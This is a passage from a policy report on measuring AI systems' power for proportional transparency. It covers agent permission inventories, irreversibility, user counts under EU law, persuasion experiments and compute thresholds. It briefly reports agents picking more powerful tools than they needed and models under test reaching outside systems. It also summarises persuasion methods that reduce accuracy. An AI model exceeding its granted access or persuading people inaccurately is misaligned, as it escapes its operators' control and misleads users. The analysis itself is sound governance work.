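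|---|---|---|---|
| Read stock levels | 30,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Read suppliers' prices | 50,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Read past invoices | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Edit draft orders | 12,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Order standard goods | 9,900 | 1,200,000 | 0 |
| Order made-to-measure goods | 99 | 300,000 | 99 |
| Sign supply contracts | 1 | 500,000 | 1 |
| Email suppliers | 4,000 | 0 | 4,000 |

If we count permissions, the agent scores 8, and reading stock levels adds as much to the score as signing contracts. The company could cut the score to 6 by putting stock levels, prices and invoices into one database with one read permission, but the agent would be no less powerful. Halving the spending limit would matter a great deal but leave the score at 8.

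If we count money, standard goods make up 60% of the total, the single contract makes up a quarter, and reading and email add nothing. This measure is closer to what an inspector would want to know, although it still doesn't account for what a human buyer would have spent.

Counting irreversible actions gives a total of 4,100, about 98% of them emails. An email is irreversible because the sender cannot take it back, but most of these probably just ask suppliers about delivery dates. The contract also counts as one action, the same as each email.

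*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) combines money and irreversibility by charging each action for the loss that would remain after any refund or other recovery. The method uses a cautious estimate of that loss, but simple averages will do for an example. Suppose the company could recover 90% of the cost of standard goods, none of the cost of made-to-measure goods and half the value of the contract. The remaining loss would be $120,000 for standard goods, $300,000 for made-to-measure goods and $250,000 for the contract. Made-to-measure goods now account for the largest loss, though they are only 15% of the spending.

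Emails still count as zero, even if one reveals the company's trade secrets. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler accept that money, data loss, availability and legal exposure may have no common unit. The charge would then be a list of separate numbers. A regulator could set a threshold for each number but would have no single ranking.

Their main example is also about purchasing, and shows why an inventory should cover all of a company's agents together. Fifty agents may each place orders of up to 50,000 dollars, while the company can tolerate a total exposure of 250,000 dollars a day. When a supplier's prices jump, all fifty have the same reason to buy at once. In simulations with limits only on individual agents, every order was within the rules, but the average exposure was 2.4 times the tolerated amount, and 48 times that amount with a thousand agents and the same tolerance.

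### Deciding what is irreversible

The last column of the inventory is the hardest to fill in. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts actions into four classes: those that change nothing, those that have an exact inverse, those that need compensation that has a cost, and those that cannot be compensated for. Waghmare and Sufi's *Can You Undo It?* (2026) uses five classes, adding one for actions that are hard to recover from because recovery needs a human, an outside process or unlimited effort.

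Waghmare and Sufi applied their classes to 536 real tools on 20 MCP servers. Their draft labels classed 62.1% of the tools as having no effect and 21.5% as irreversible. When Sufi reviewed a sample with an AI system's help, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft, and 67 were higher. The draft labels also differed from classes derived from the tools' built-in descriptions in 118 of 481 cases. Some of the disagreement arose because the rules were unclear about matters such as whether to assume that an outsider might have seen a change before somebody reversed it.

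Reversibility also depends on where an agent uses a tool. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs containing unsaved text and then reopened them. Chromium and Firefox restored the text if it was in a plain text box, but Safari did not. In another test, restoring an old copy of a file removed the agent's mistake along with everything a colleague had written since. A list of tool names is therefore not enough for an inspector to work out which actions are irreversible.

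### Access that the inventory misses

An agent may effectively have more permissions than its operator granted. Parkinson and colleagues define an agent's effective authority as every operation it can cause, including through credentials its tools hold. A tool might keep an old token that still opens an account the operator has forgotten. The component that issues permissions can count only those it has issued, and Parkinson and colleagues regard accounting accurately for the rest as an open research problem. In 2026, several developers disclosed that models under test had reached real outside systems. An inventory of intended permissions would have understated those models' reach.

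Agents can also extend their influence through one another. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) points out that an agent may be unable to open sensitive data but able to approve someone else's access to it. Permissions can also combine across agents. Suppose the purchasing agent can add suppliers to a shared list, and a separate payment agent pays any supplier on the list that sends an invoice. The purchasing agent can then affect who gets paid without having permission to make payments.

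Parisel measures this kind of reach by drawing links between agents. One agent may influence another if it can write something the other reads, or if they can communicate directly. Parisel draws the link only if the agents' actions are far enough apart in the organisation, using the distance

d = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

where D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, and F is between 1 and 2, depending on how sensitive they are. For two resources with only the whole company in common, D is 0 and the distance is at least 0.5. For different resources within one department, D is at least 1 and the distance is at most 0.25. With a threshold of 0.3, a link between purchasing and payroll would count, but one between two purchasing agents with no access outside their department would not.

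An agent's "effective autonomy" then includes the actions of every agent it can reach through these links. In this report's terms, that is closer to power than to autonomy. It is also a cautious upper limit, since Parisel doesn't claim that every link gives one agent control over another. The organisation chooses the threshold, and a lower one can add links and make the same agents look more powerful. A better formula wouldn't remove the difficulty entirely, because it is generally difficult to determine whether someone could eventually acquire a given right unless the system is restricted. Parisel cites Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman for this classic result in computer security.

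### Permissions that nobody uses

An inventory can also exaggerate an agent's influence. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis of several cloud services in which accounts used only 1% of their permissions. They also cite a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more access than they needed. If agents are similar, a ranking by permissions would mostly reflect how carefully their operators set them up.

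Logs can correct for this, because they show which permissions an agent used. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler analysed 38,452 recorded runs from two public sets of agent tests and found that 22% of tool calls had external effects, such as paying, deleting or sending something. But logs only cover past behaviour, and an agent may later use permissions it hasn't used before. Parkinson and colleagues cite tests of 11 agents in 544 scenarios, in which six of the agents, over 30% of the time, chose a more powerful tool than they needed. An inspector would do best to record both the permissions granted, as an upper limit on intended reach, and the permissions used.

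Both counts describe the operator at least as much as the model. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that the same model can have a very different profile depending on its environment and tools. If the company raised the purchasing agent's limit from 2 million to 4 million dollars a month, the agent would become more powerful without any change to its model. A rule based on permissions could then make more of its reasoning visible, even though the agent did not choose the new limit.

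### Advice to powerful people

The hypothetical chat assistant has no tools, credentials or money to list in its inventory. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel nevertheless rated ChatGPT-3.5, which also had no tools, at E.2 because its replies could influence people's thinking and decisions.

Suppose a finance minister asks the assistant whether to cut fuel tax, finds the answer convincing and changes the budget. The assistant has then helped move billions of dollars through the minister's authority, while the purchasing agent, with its eight permissions, can spend at most 24 million dollars a year.

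To include such cases, we would need to know whose advice changes the minister's decisions, which we can't learn from a list of permissions. If we only extended Parisel's links to people, anyone who can talk to the minister would share in her power, including her driver as well as the assistant.

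## Number of users and effect on people

The hypothetical chat assistant has no permissions to list, but it would rank far above the purchasing agent and the research agent by number of users. European law already ties transparency to audience size. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's main law on online platforms and search engines, imposes extra duties on services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population.

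### How the Digital Services Act counts users

Providers count their own users and publish the monthly average for the previous six months every six months. A service with 40, 42, 44, 46, 48 and 50 million users in successive months would average 45 million, which is enough to qualify, even though it was below that threshold for the first three months. For a search engine, a user ("active recipient" in the Act) is anyone who has entered a query and seen the results, with or without an account. Providers should try not to count someone twice for using both a phone and a laptop, and they may leave out bots, but the Act doesn't require them to track people to get the number right.

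Once a service reaches the threshold, the European Commission can designate it as "very large", and the extra duties begin four months later. The provider must assess and reduce the risks its service poses, including risks to elections, public security, children and users' mental well-being. It must also pay for a yearly independent audit and keep a public archive of its advertisements. Regulators can ask it to explain how its algorithms work and how it tested them, and approved researchers can request data. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

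The EU's Digital Services Act is one of the existing laws closest to proportional transparency. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, justified three new designations in August 2026 as "in line with their large impact on our citizens and society", according to Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026). But the number of users is the evidence of impact that triggers a designation. The duties also hardly grow above the threshold, so a service with 450 million users has much the same duties as one with 45 million.

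Companies have disputed the counts in court. The fashion retailer Zalando had over 83 million monthly users, but argued that only about 30 million should count, because the EU's Digital Services Act covers platforms that carry other sellers' content and Zalando also sells its own stock. In September 2025 the EU's General Court ruled against Zalando because it could not show which visitors had seen only its own goods. A week later, the same court ruled in favour of Meta and TikTok in a case about the supervision fees that designated services pay, which depend partly on user numbers. The court held that the Commission had used the wrong legal procedure to adopt its method for counting users.

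### ChatGPT's designation

The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). It was the first AI chatbot to receive the designation (Search Engine Journal, *ChatGPT Is Now A “Very Large Online Search Engine” In The EU*). As of December 2026 the extra duties had not yet begun, because OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply.

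The EU user count covers only ChatGPT's web search feature. Digital Watch's *ChatGPT search grows rapidly in Europe* gives early averages of 11.2 million and then 41.3 million monthly users. Euronews (2025) reported an average of 120.4 million for the six months to September 2025, which OpenAI specified was not "ChatGPT use as a whole". The average had reached 185.6 million by September 2026, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, which adds that nobody should use the figure except to comply with the Act.

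The threshold was slow to take effect for ChatGPT, with the resulting duties beginning about 15 months after OpenAI published a user figure nearly three times the threshold in October 2025. Part of the difficulty was deciding what kind of service ChatGPT is. The Commission classified it as a "hybrid service" that counts as a search engine because it can search the web to respond to queries.

In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out that only some ChatGPT users use the search feature. A person who asks about chest pain and gets an answer without a web search might not be counted. It is unclear whether the chat function will ever be designated in its own right. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that OpenAI may have to assess the chat function's risks anyway, because the Digital Services Act covers systems related to a designated service.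 They also expect researchers to gain access to data about how ChatGPT selects and cites its sources.

The Commission has indicated that the Act could also cover large AI models if a company built them into a service that was already designated, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*. Two similar assistants could then face different duties because one of them is part of a designated social network.

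### User numbers in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has its own user criteria, which apply to models rather than services. The Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model usually falls into this group because of the amount of computing used to train it, but the Commission can also designate a model after considering the criteria in Annex XIII, which include its size, training data, capabilities, autonomy and access to tools.

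Two of the criteria concern reach. The first is whether the model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU's internal market, which the Act presumes once the developer has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The second is the number of registered end users, for which the Annex gives no figure.

Business users are a useful addition because each may expose many other people to the model. But a model that 10,000 bakeries use to write menus would meet the presumption, while one that 50 banks use to assess millions of loan applications would not. The Commission could still designate the banks' model, because the Annex only lists factors to consider.

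*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) also treats the number of users as a possible threshold, as a measure of "downstream impact". It calls thresholds imperfect but often necessary, and recommends that policymakers be able to change both the metric and the threshold's value.

### What counts as a user

Companies publish much larger totals for other audiences. On the day of the designation, OpenAI told advertisers in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that ChatGPT had more than 1 billion weekly active users. In November, an OpenAI product lead put the number of active users at 1.2 billion, up 200 million in two months, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (2026).

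Google's Gemini app also has over a billion users, but this is a monthly count. Alphabet's earnings release mentions only "one billion users", while its investor presentation specifies monthly active users (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). Monthly counts can be considerably higher than weekly ones because someone who opens an assistant once a month appears in every monthly count but in only about one in four weekly counts.

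Meta has claimed 1 billion monthly users for Meta AI. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* attributes this figure mainly to Meta's integration of the assistant into WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram. A person who taps the assistant once while looking for a friend's message might count the same as someone who consults it about a divorce.

Anthropic's IPO filing reports 11,900 customers above $100,000 (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). Each of these customers may be a whole company with thousands of staff and millions of customers.

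| Service | Published figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Over 1 billion | People active in a week, worldwide |
| ChatGPT search | 185.6 million | People in the EU who use search in a month, averaged over six months |
| Gemini app | Over 1 billion | People active in a month, worldwide |
| Meta AI | 1 billion | People active in a month, including inside Meta's other apps |
| Claude | 11,900 | Customers above 100,000 dollars |

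All of these figures come from the companies, which have reasons to report a large audience to investors and a small one to regulators. The figures also leave out many people whom the models reach indirectly. Other companies build Google's models into their own software, and a customer who talks to a bank's chatbot isn't a user of the Gemini app, even if a Gemini model writes every reply. Rijo reports that Google's models were processing nearly 32 billion tokens (word fragments) a minute for such software in late October.

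The totals also don't show how much each person uses an assistant. Epoch AI found that the number of ChatGPT messages grew faster than the number of weekly users between June 2024 and June 2025. In the United States, ChatGPT's share of prompts to seven assistants fell from 70% to 50% in the first half of 2026, according to Comscore figures that Rijo cites, while the number of ChatGPT search users in Europe kept rising.

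### What persuasion experiments have found

Reach is the number of people who use a system, and effect is the difference it makes to each of them. The two need to be measured separately because requests differ in how much they can affect a person. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports, from OpenAI's data, that practical advice made up 28.1% of requests and writing 21%. Advice on whether to leave a job can change a person's life, but correcting the grammar of a resignation letter probably won't. The data cover only ChatGPT's plans for individuals, according to *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (OpenAI, 2026), so they exclude most use at work through company accounts.

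The best evidence about effect on people comes from randomised experiments on political persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain took part, discussing 707 political issues with 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of a control group.

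A conversation with GPT-4o changed opinions about 40% more than reading a short persuasive message from the same model. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained. When Hackenburg and colleagues combined the most persuasive methods, opinions shifted by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who had initially disagreed.

Extra training for persuasion increased the persuasive effect by up to 51%, and a better prompt increased it by up to 27%. The best prompt told the model to give as many facts as possible. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than a point on average. Larger models were more persuasive, but a small open model with persuasion training could match GPT-4o. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

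The finding about tailoring conflicts with a smaller experiment in Nature Human Behaviour. Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either a human or GPT-4. When the researchers gave GPT-4 its opponent's age, politics and a few other details, it was the more persuasive debater in 64% of the debates that had a clear winner. Without those details, its advantage over humans was not statistically significant. Hackenburg's study has a far larger sample and covers many more issues, so its estimate of the average effect is more reliable, but tailoring may still help in a debate.

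Lin and colleagues studied real elections in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, published in Nature in the same month. About 2,300 Americans talked to a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. The model arguing for Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of video advertisements in earlier elections. The model arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, voters moved about 10 points towards a candidate they had opposed. Models were much less persuasive when the researchers barred them from using facts.

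In a 2024 experiment in Science, Costello and colleagues had about 2,200 people talk with GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months.

All these experiments measured the effect on people who sat through a conversation with a model instructed to change their minds. In a 2025 study with about 10,400 participants, Zhongren Chen and colleagues also accounted for the chance that people would be exposed to the persuasion at all. They found that chatbots were about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements once people had seen either one, but that getting voters to start a political conversation with a chatbot was a serious obstacle. They estimated a cost of 48 to 74 dollars per persuaded voter, somewhat less than the roughly 100 dollars for traditional methods.

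An ordinary assistant reaches people more easily because its users come to it. But it usually isn't instructed to persuade anyone, so the experiments probably overstate its effect in a typical conversation. They can also miss the effects of hundreds of conversations over a year, and none of them measured decisions about medicine or money.

### An estimate for the chat assistant

Suppose the developer of the invented chat assistant instructs it to argue for a yes vote in a referendum, and all 100 million users can vote. The number of votes it changes is roughly

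changed votes = users × D × S × L × V × N

where D is the share of users who discuss the referendum with it, S is the immediate shift in points, and L is the share of the shift that lasts until polling day. V is the share of people whose vote changes for each point of lasting shift, and N is the share of the effect that a rival assistant or another source would not have produced anyway.

| | Low | Middle | High |
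|---|---|---|---|
| D: users who discuss it | 1% | 10% | 30% |
| S: immediate shift | 1 point | 4 points | 10 points |
| L: share that lasts | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| V: votes changed per point | 0.5% | 1% | 1% |
| N: share not produced anyway | 20% | 50% | 100% |
| Changed votes | 300 | 80,000 | 1,500,000 |

The shifts are close to those Lin and colleagues measured, except the low one, which allows for a less persuasive assistant. The lasting shares are based on Hackenburg and colleagues' result after a month. The other three rows are guesses.

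The 1% for V assumes that opinions are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and that everyone above 50 votes yes. A one-point shift upward then changes the votes of the 1% of people between 49 and 50. If most people hold strong views, fewer are near the middle and V is lower. The formula also treats the factors as independent, but people who raise the subject with an assistant may be the easiest to persuade or may have already made up their minds.

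The middle estimate is 0.8% of the 10 million people who discuss the referendum. This corresponds to a Dahl's M of 0.008, where M is the difference between the probabilities of a yes vote with and without the assistant. The high estimate is 5,000 times the low one, although the number of users is the same in all three columns. Most of the uncertainty is about effect, which a count of users doesn't measure.

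The estimate is also limited to a single question on which the assistant pushes everyone the same way. An assistant that persuaded half its users to vote yes and the other half to vote no could change many votes without changing the result. Whether that counts as a lot of influence depends on whether one cares about the effect on individual voters or on the referendum's result.

### Mistakes that many copies share

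A human adviser who is wrong about a drug misleads one group of patients. If a model is wrong about it, every copy may give the same answer on the same day. Suppose a million people each ask for advice that has a probability p of being wrong, and the errors have a correlation ρ, where 0 means they are independent and 1 means they always occur together. The average number of bad answers is np, with n the number of people, but the standard deviation, which indicates how far the number typically is from its average, is

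√(n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ))

If a million people ask for advice in a day and each has a 1% chance of getting a bad answer, the average is 10,000 bad answers, however correlated the errors are. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation is only about 100, so a day with 11,000 bad answers would be extremely unlikely. With a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation is about 31,000. With a correlation of 1, there is a 99% chance that nobody gets bad advice and a 1% chance that all million people do. Hospitals can cope with a small, steady number of mistakes much more easily than with a million at once.

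When several products use the same model, counting each product's users separately underestimates how many people one error in the model can affect. Different models can also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025), a study of over 350 models, found that on one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

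Measuring a system's influence as the difference it makes can understate that influence when several systems behave alike. If five assistants would all give the same bad advice, removing one would change little, because its users would get the same advice from the other four. Each assistant's measured influence would then be close to zero, although together the five may mislead half the country. A regulator would need to estimate the influence of the group as well as that of each assistant.

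### Users with nowhere else to go

A user count weights everyone equally, but a system has more effect on people who have no substitute for it. Digital Watch reports that OpenAI promotes ChatGPT as a help to patients in rural areas. Someone who lives a day's drive from a doctor may act on its advice without a second opinion, while a user in a city can see a pharmacist in ten minutes.

Substitutes can also be harder to find than they seem. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT. So many users complained that the company soon restored GPT-4o for paying customers. Some users did not regard the newer model as a replacement, even though it came from the same company and was in the same app.

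Outages offer a way to measure reliance on an AI assistant without reading anyone's conversations. The assistant is easy to replace if most users switch to a rival within an hour of a failure, but not if a clinic has to cancel its appointments. Measurements from a short outage would still understate slow effects, such as the loss of skills that people have stopped practising.

### Small audiences with large effects

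In August 2025 the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper Dagens Industri that he often used AI tools such as ChatGPT for a second opinion. He counts as one user in any published total, regardless of his power. Weighting users by their power would require somebody to rank them and find out which of them use an assistant for their work, which would be far more intrusive than counting them.

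User counts also exclude people who are affected by a system but do not use it. The hypothetical purchasing agent has a single corporate user, but if it drops a supplier, the supplier's staff may lose their jobs. A bank's lending system may have 20 users at the bank and a million applicants. For such systems, a regulator would do better to count the people the system makes or influences decisions about.

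The research agent scores lowest, with no audience under the DSA and no registered business users to count toward the AI Act's presumption. Counting the laboratory's researchers would raise its score to a few hundred but still leave out its influence through the later models it helps develop. A rule based on audience size would apply only after the laboratory released those models, when the agent's work on them was over.

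### Whether the audience belongs to the system or the company

Companies regularly change the model in a product while keeping the rest of it the same. On 9 October 2026, according to Rijo, Google removed two models from free Gemini accounts, leaving only Flash-Lite. Free users were still using the same app. A new model therefore starts with the product's existing users, and a model that Meta puts into WhatsApp starts with an enormous number of them.

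User numbers therefore mostly measure the influence of the company, or at least of its product. This is acceptable in a law like the DSA, because the duties fall on the company, which chose to build the audience. But a large number of users is a poor reason to reduce a system's own privacy.

The effect per user depends more on the system. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, how much people changed their minds on the same issues varied with both the model and the prompt. The company usually writes the prompt and chooses the training. A developer could isolate the model's effect by keeping the app and its instructions the same, giving a random half of users a different model, and comparing what the two groups later decide. Developers already run such trials to find out which model people prefer.

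## Training compute and developer size

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is by far the most common basis for thresholds in AI policy, according to Bommasani and colleagues. Unlike an audience, it is a property of the model, so a company can't change it by putting the model into a different product. Some laws combine a compute threshold with a test of the developer's size, such as annual revenue.

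### Estimating training compute

The usual estimate for a language model is

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the weights that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens in the training text. To process one token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation.

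Suppose the invented chat assistant's model has 200 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. Its training compute is then

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Some models use only a small subset of their parameters for each token, in which case N counts only the parameters used. A model with 2 trillion parameters that used 200 billion per token would have the same total.

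Someone who knows neither N nor D can estimate the total from the hardware. If 10,000 chips can each do 10^15 operations a second and run for 60 days at 35% of that speed, they also do about 1.8 × 10^25 operations.

Neither method specifies which operations belong in the total. When a developer uses one model to write training text for another, the operations used to write it could count towards either model, both or neither. Bommasani and colleagues list such synthetic data among the practices that now complicate the accounting.

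### Why regulators chose it

Bommasani and colleagues compare possible thresholds by when their values become known, how hard they are to measure, and whether outsiders can check them. Training compute does well on the first two criteria. Developers estimate it before training starts because they need a budget, and fairly authoritative methods exist for measuring it. Test results are available only after training, and effects on the public are known only after release. A duty based on compute can therefore begin before a system has influenced anyone.

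Outsiders can check a training compute figure if they run or monitor the computing facilities. Without such checks, companies may conclude that a rule doesn't apply to them. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI policy in New York that left this decision to the companies, with widespread "null compliance".

Compute also gives some indication of a model's capability. Researchers have found "scaling laws", by which performance improves predictably with more compute, data and parameters. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes these laws as the foundation of compute thresholds.

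### The thresholds in law

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. The Commission can change this threshold as algorithms and hardware improve.

In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set the threshold for reporting to the federal government ten times as high, at 10^26. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California and New York have since adopted the same threshold in state law.

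| Law | Threshold | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, track serious incidents, maintain cybersecurity | In force |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations; further duties above 500 million dollars in revenue | Publish transparency reports and report safety incidents; large developers also publish a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
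| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 operations; further duties above 500 million dollars in revenue | The same, with incident reports due within 72 hours; large developers also register with the state | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains that New York's revenue test covers the previous calendar year and includes a developer's affiliates, so a company can't avoid it by moving its AI work into a subsidiary. A start-up with a very large model and little revenue must still publish transparency reports and report incidents.

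New York opened its AI safety registration portal on 10 November. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), which also reports that an Illinois law, SB 315, starts in 2027. A week after the portal opened, New York's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes's *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

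AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. But in New York, some of the disclosure is only to the state, because incident reports are exempt from its public records law.

At the end of 2024, about 20 models appeared to be above 10^25 FLOP and no known model was above 10^26, according to Epoch AI data that Pistillo and Villalobos cite. At least one model has probably passed 10^26 since then. Chip Dispatch expects that OpenAI and Anthropic will have to register in New York, which would mean that each has a model above 10^26, but neither the Act nor the state's announcement names any company.

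### Four ways to stay under a threshold

Pistillo and Villalobos describe four techniques that can make a model more capable without adding training compute that a law would count. They wrote about the EU's AI Act and the American executive order before either state law existed.

The simplest is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data. The executive order left it unclear whether this counted. If a developer trained a model with 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP and used another 20% of that amount for fine-tuning, the model would cross the order's 10^26 threshold, at 1.14 × 10^26, only if the fine-tuning counted. Pistillo and Villalobos found that fine-tuning significantly improves performance, by about 2%, once it reaches 14.4% of the original compute. They recommended counting it when it exceeds 15%. SB 53 counts all of the developer's fine-tuning and reinforcement learning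 toward the total.

A developer can also use an existing model to train a new one. In knowledge distillation, for example, a "student" model learns to reproduce a "teacher" model's outputs. Distillation can cut the compute needed about tenfold, so a model that would have taken 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train might take 5 × 10^24, half the EU threshold. Neither the Act nor the executive order made clear whether reuse counted if the teacher was below the threshold.

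In model expansion, the developer enlarges a small trained model and continues training it, which reduces training compute by 20% to 76%. With a 76% reduction, a model that would have needed 4 × 10^25 FLOP needs just under 10^25.

The fourth technique uses more inference compute, which is the computing a trained model does to answer questions. The model might reason for longer, or write a thousand answers and choose the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference compute can make up for about 100 times less training compute. For mathematics and coding, 100,000 to a million times more inference compute can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times more training compute.

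These savings are rough estimates, since most come from experiments that weren't designed to measure them. The techniques also cost money to run. A company with 100 million users could hardly afford a thousand times more computing for every reply, but a laboratory might pay for it on a few research problems. But *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) found that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, a result that cost $1,000 would cost about $6 two years later.

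### Computing spent when a model is used

Regulators could respond by also counting inference compute. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) surveyed the EU's AI Act, the revoked American order and Britain's non-statutory code of practice, and found that none attaches any duty to inference compute. The thresholds in SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which the survey leaves out, also refer to training.

Inference compute rises with use, which gives it one clear advantage over training compute as a measure of influence. Generating a token takes about two FLOP per parameter, or 4 × 10^11 FLOP for the chat assistant's model. If each of its 100 million users receives 1,000 tokens a day, the assistant uses 4 × 10^22 FLOP a day and matches its training compute in 450 days. With a thousand users, matching it would take over 100,000 years.

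However, a model that reasons at length about a crossword would score higher on inference compute than one that approves a loan in a single word. The total is also hard to define because, as Osogami objects, results stored from one run can save work in another. Inference compute is best seen as a rough measure of how much work a system does, not of whether the work matters.

Checking inference compute would also be more intrusive than checking training compute. A training run is a long job for one identifiable customer, while inference consists of a vast number of small requests, many of them sent by other programs. Ansari points out that monitoring individual queries affects users' privacy in a way that monitoring training runs does not. A regulator could avoid much of this intrusion by asking data centres only for totals, but those wouldn't show which system used the compute.

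Ansari rated 20 possible ways to monitor, verify or control inference and judged that the technology needed for 15 of them is already in commercial use. This rating assumes that the company running the model cooperates. Ansari rated none of the 20 as adequate against a state with advanced capabilities. People can also run small models on their own computers, where no provider monitors them.

### A fixed line in a changing field

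The computer scientist Sara Hooker made the best-known case against compute thresholds in her 2024 paper *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. According to Ansari's summary, she argued that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, that more compute does not always mean more risk, and that much of a model's capability comes from how people use it. Some later evidence supports her.

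*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of gains in training efficiency, which imply that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every six to eight months. With a halving time of eight months, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP at the start of 2024 would take about 4.4 × 10^24 three years later, which is less than half the EU threshold. The threshold would then miss the newest models with that capability, though it once covered all of them.

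Capability can also improve with little change in pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart but scored about the same on pretraining. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later training and teaching models to reason.

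Mowshowitz discusses scores for pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI published these scores for 13 models in November 2026, using text from its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR. The loss (on a logarithmic scale) fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

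Developers can lower a model's loss by using more training compute or by using it more efficiently. As they use more compute, more models exceed a fixed threshold, eventually including ordinary ones. As they become more efficient, they can build equally good models below the threshold. If both happen at once, the threshold will cover many models that don't need attention and miss some that do.

The faster pace may not continue. LessWrong user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once, which would mean that much of the jump was catching up. METR also found no similar break in two general indices of AI capability. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use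 additional output. Even so, fixing a threshold in law for five years looks unwise when the halving time is less than a year.

A threshold could use loss instead of compute. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes loss as a shared metric to inform safety standards. Developers could agree on a series of loss limits and commit not to cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. This resembles proportional transparency, although the limits would depend on how well a model predicts rather than on its influence.

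Unlike compute, loss reflects gains in efficiency. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later training stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that the capability of open-weight models at a fixed loss rises about half as fast as the capability of the best open-weight models overall. Loss also depends on the test text and on how each developer divides text into tokens, so a regulator would find it hard to compare companies.

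### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept many of these criticisms. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), treat compute as an initial filter for identifying models worth a closer look, not as a measure of risk. Bommasani and colleagues similarly say that regulators should not use compute alone, and that if they use it at all, it may work best as an easy way to screen for developers that deserve more scrutiny.

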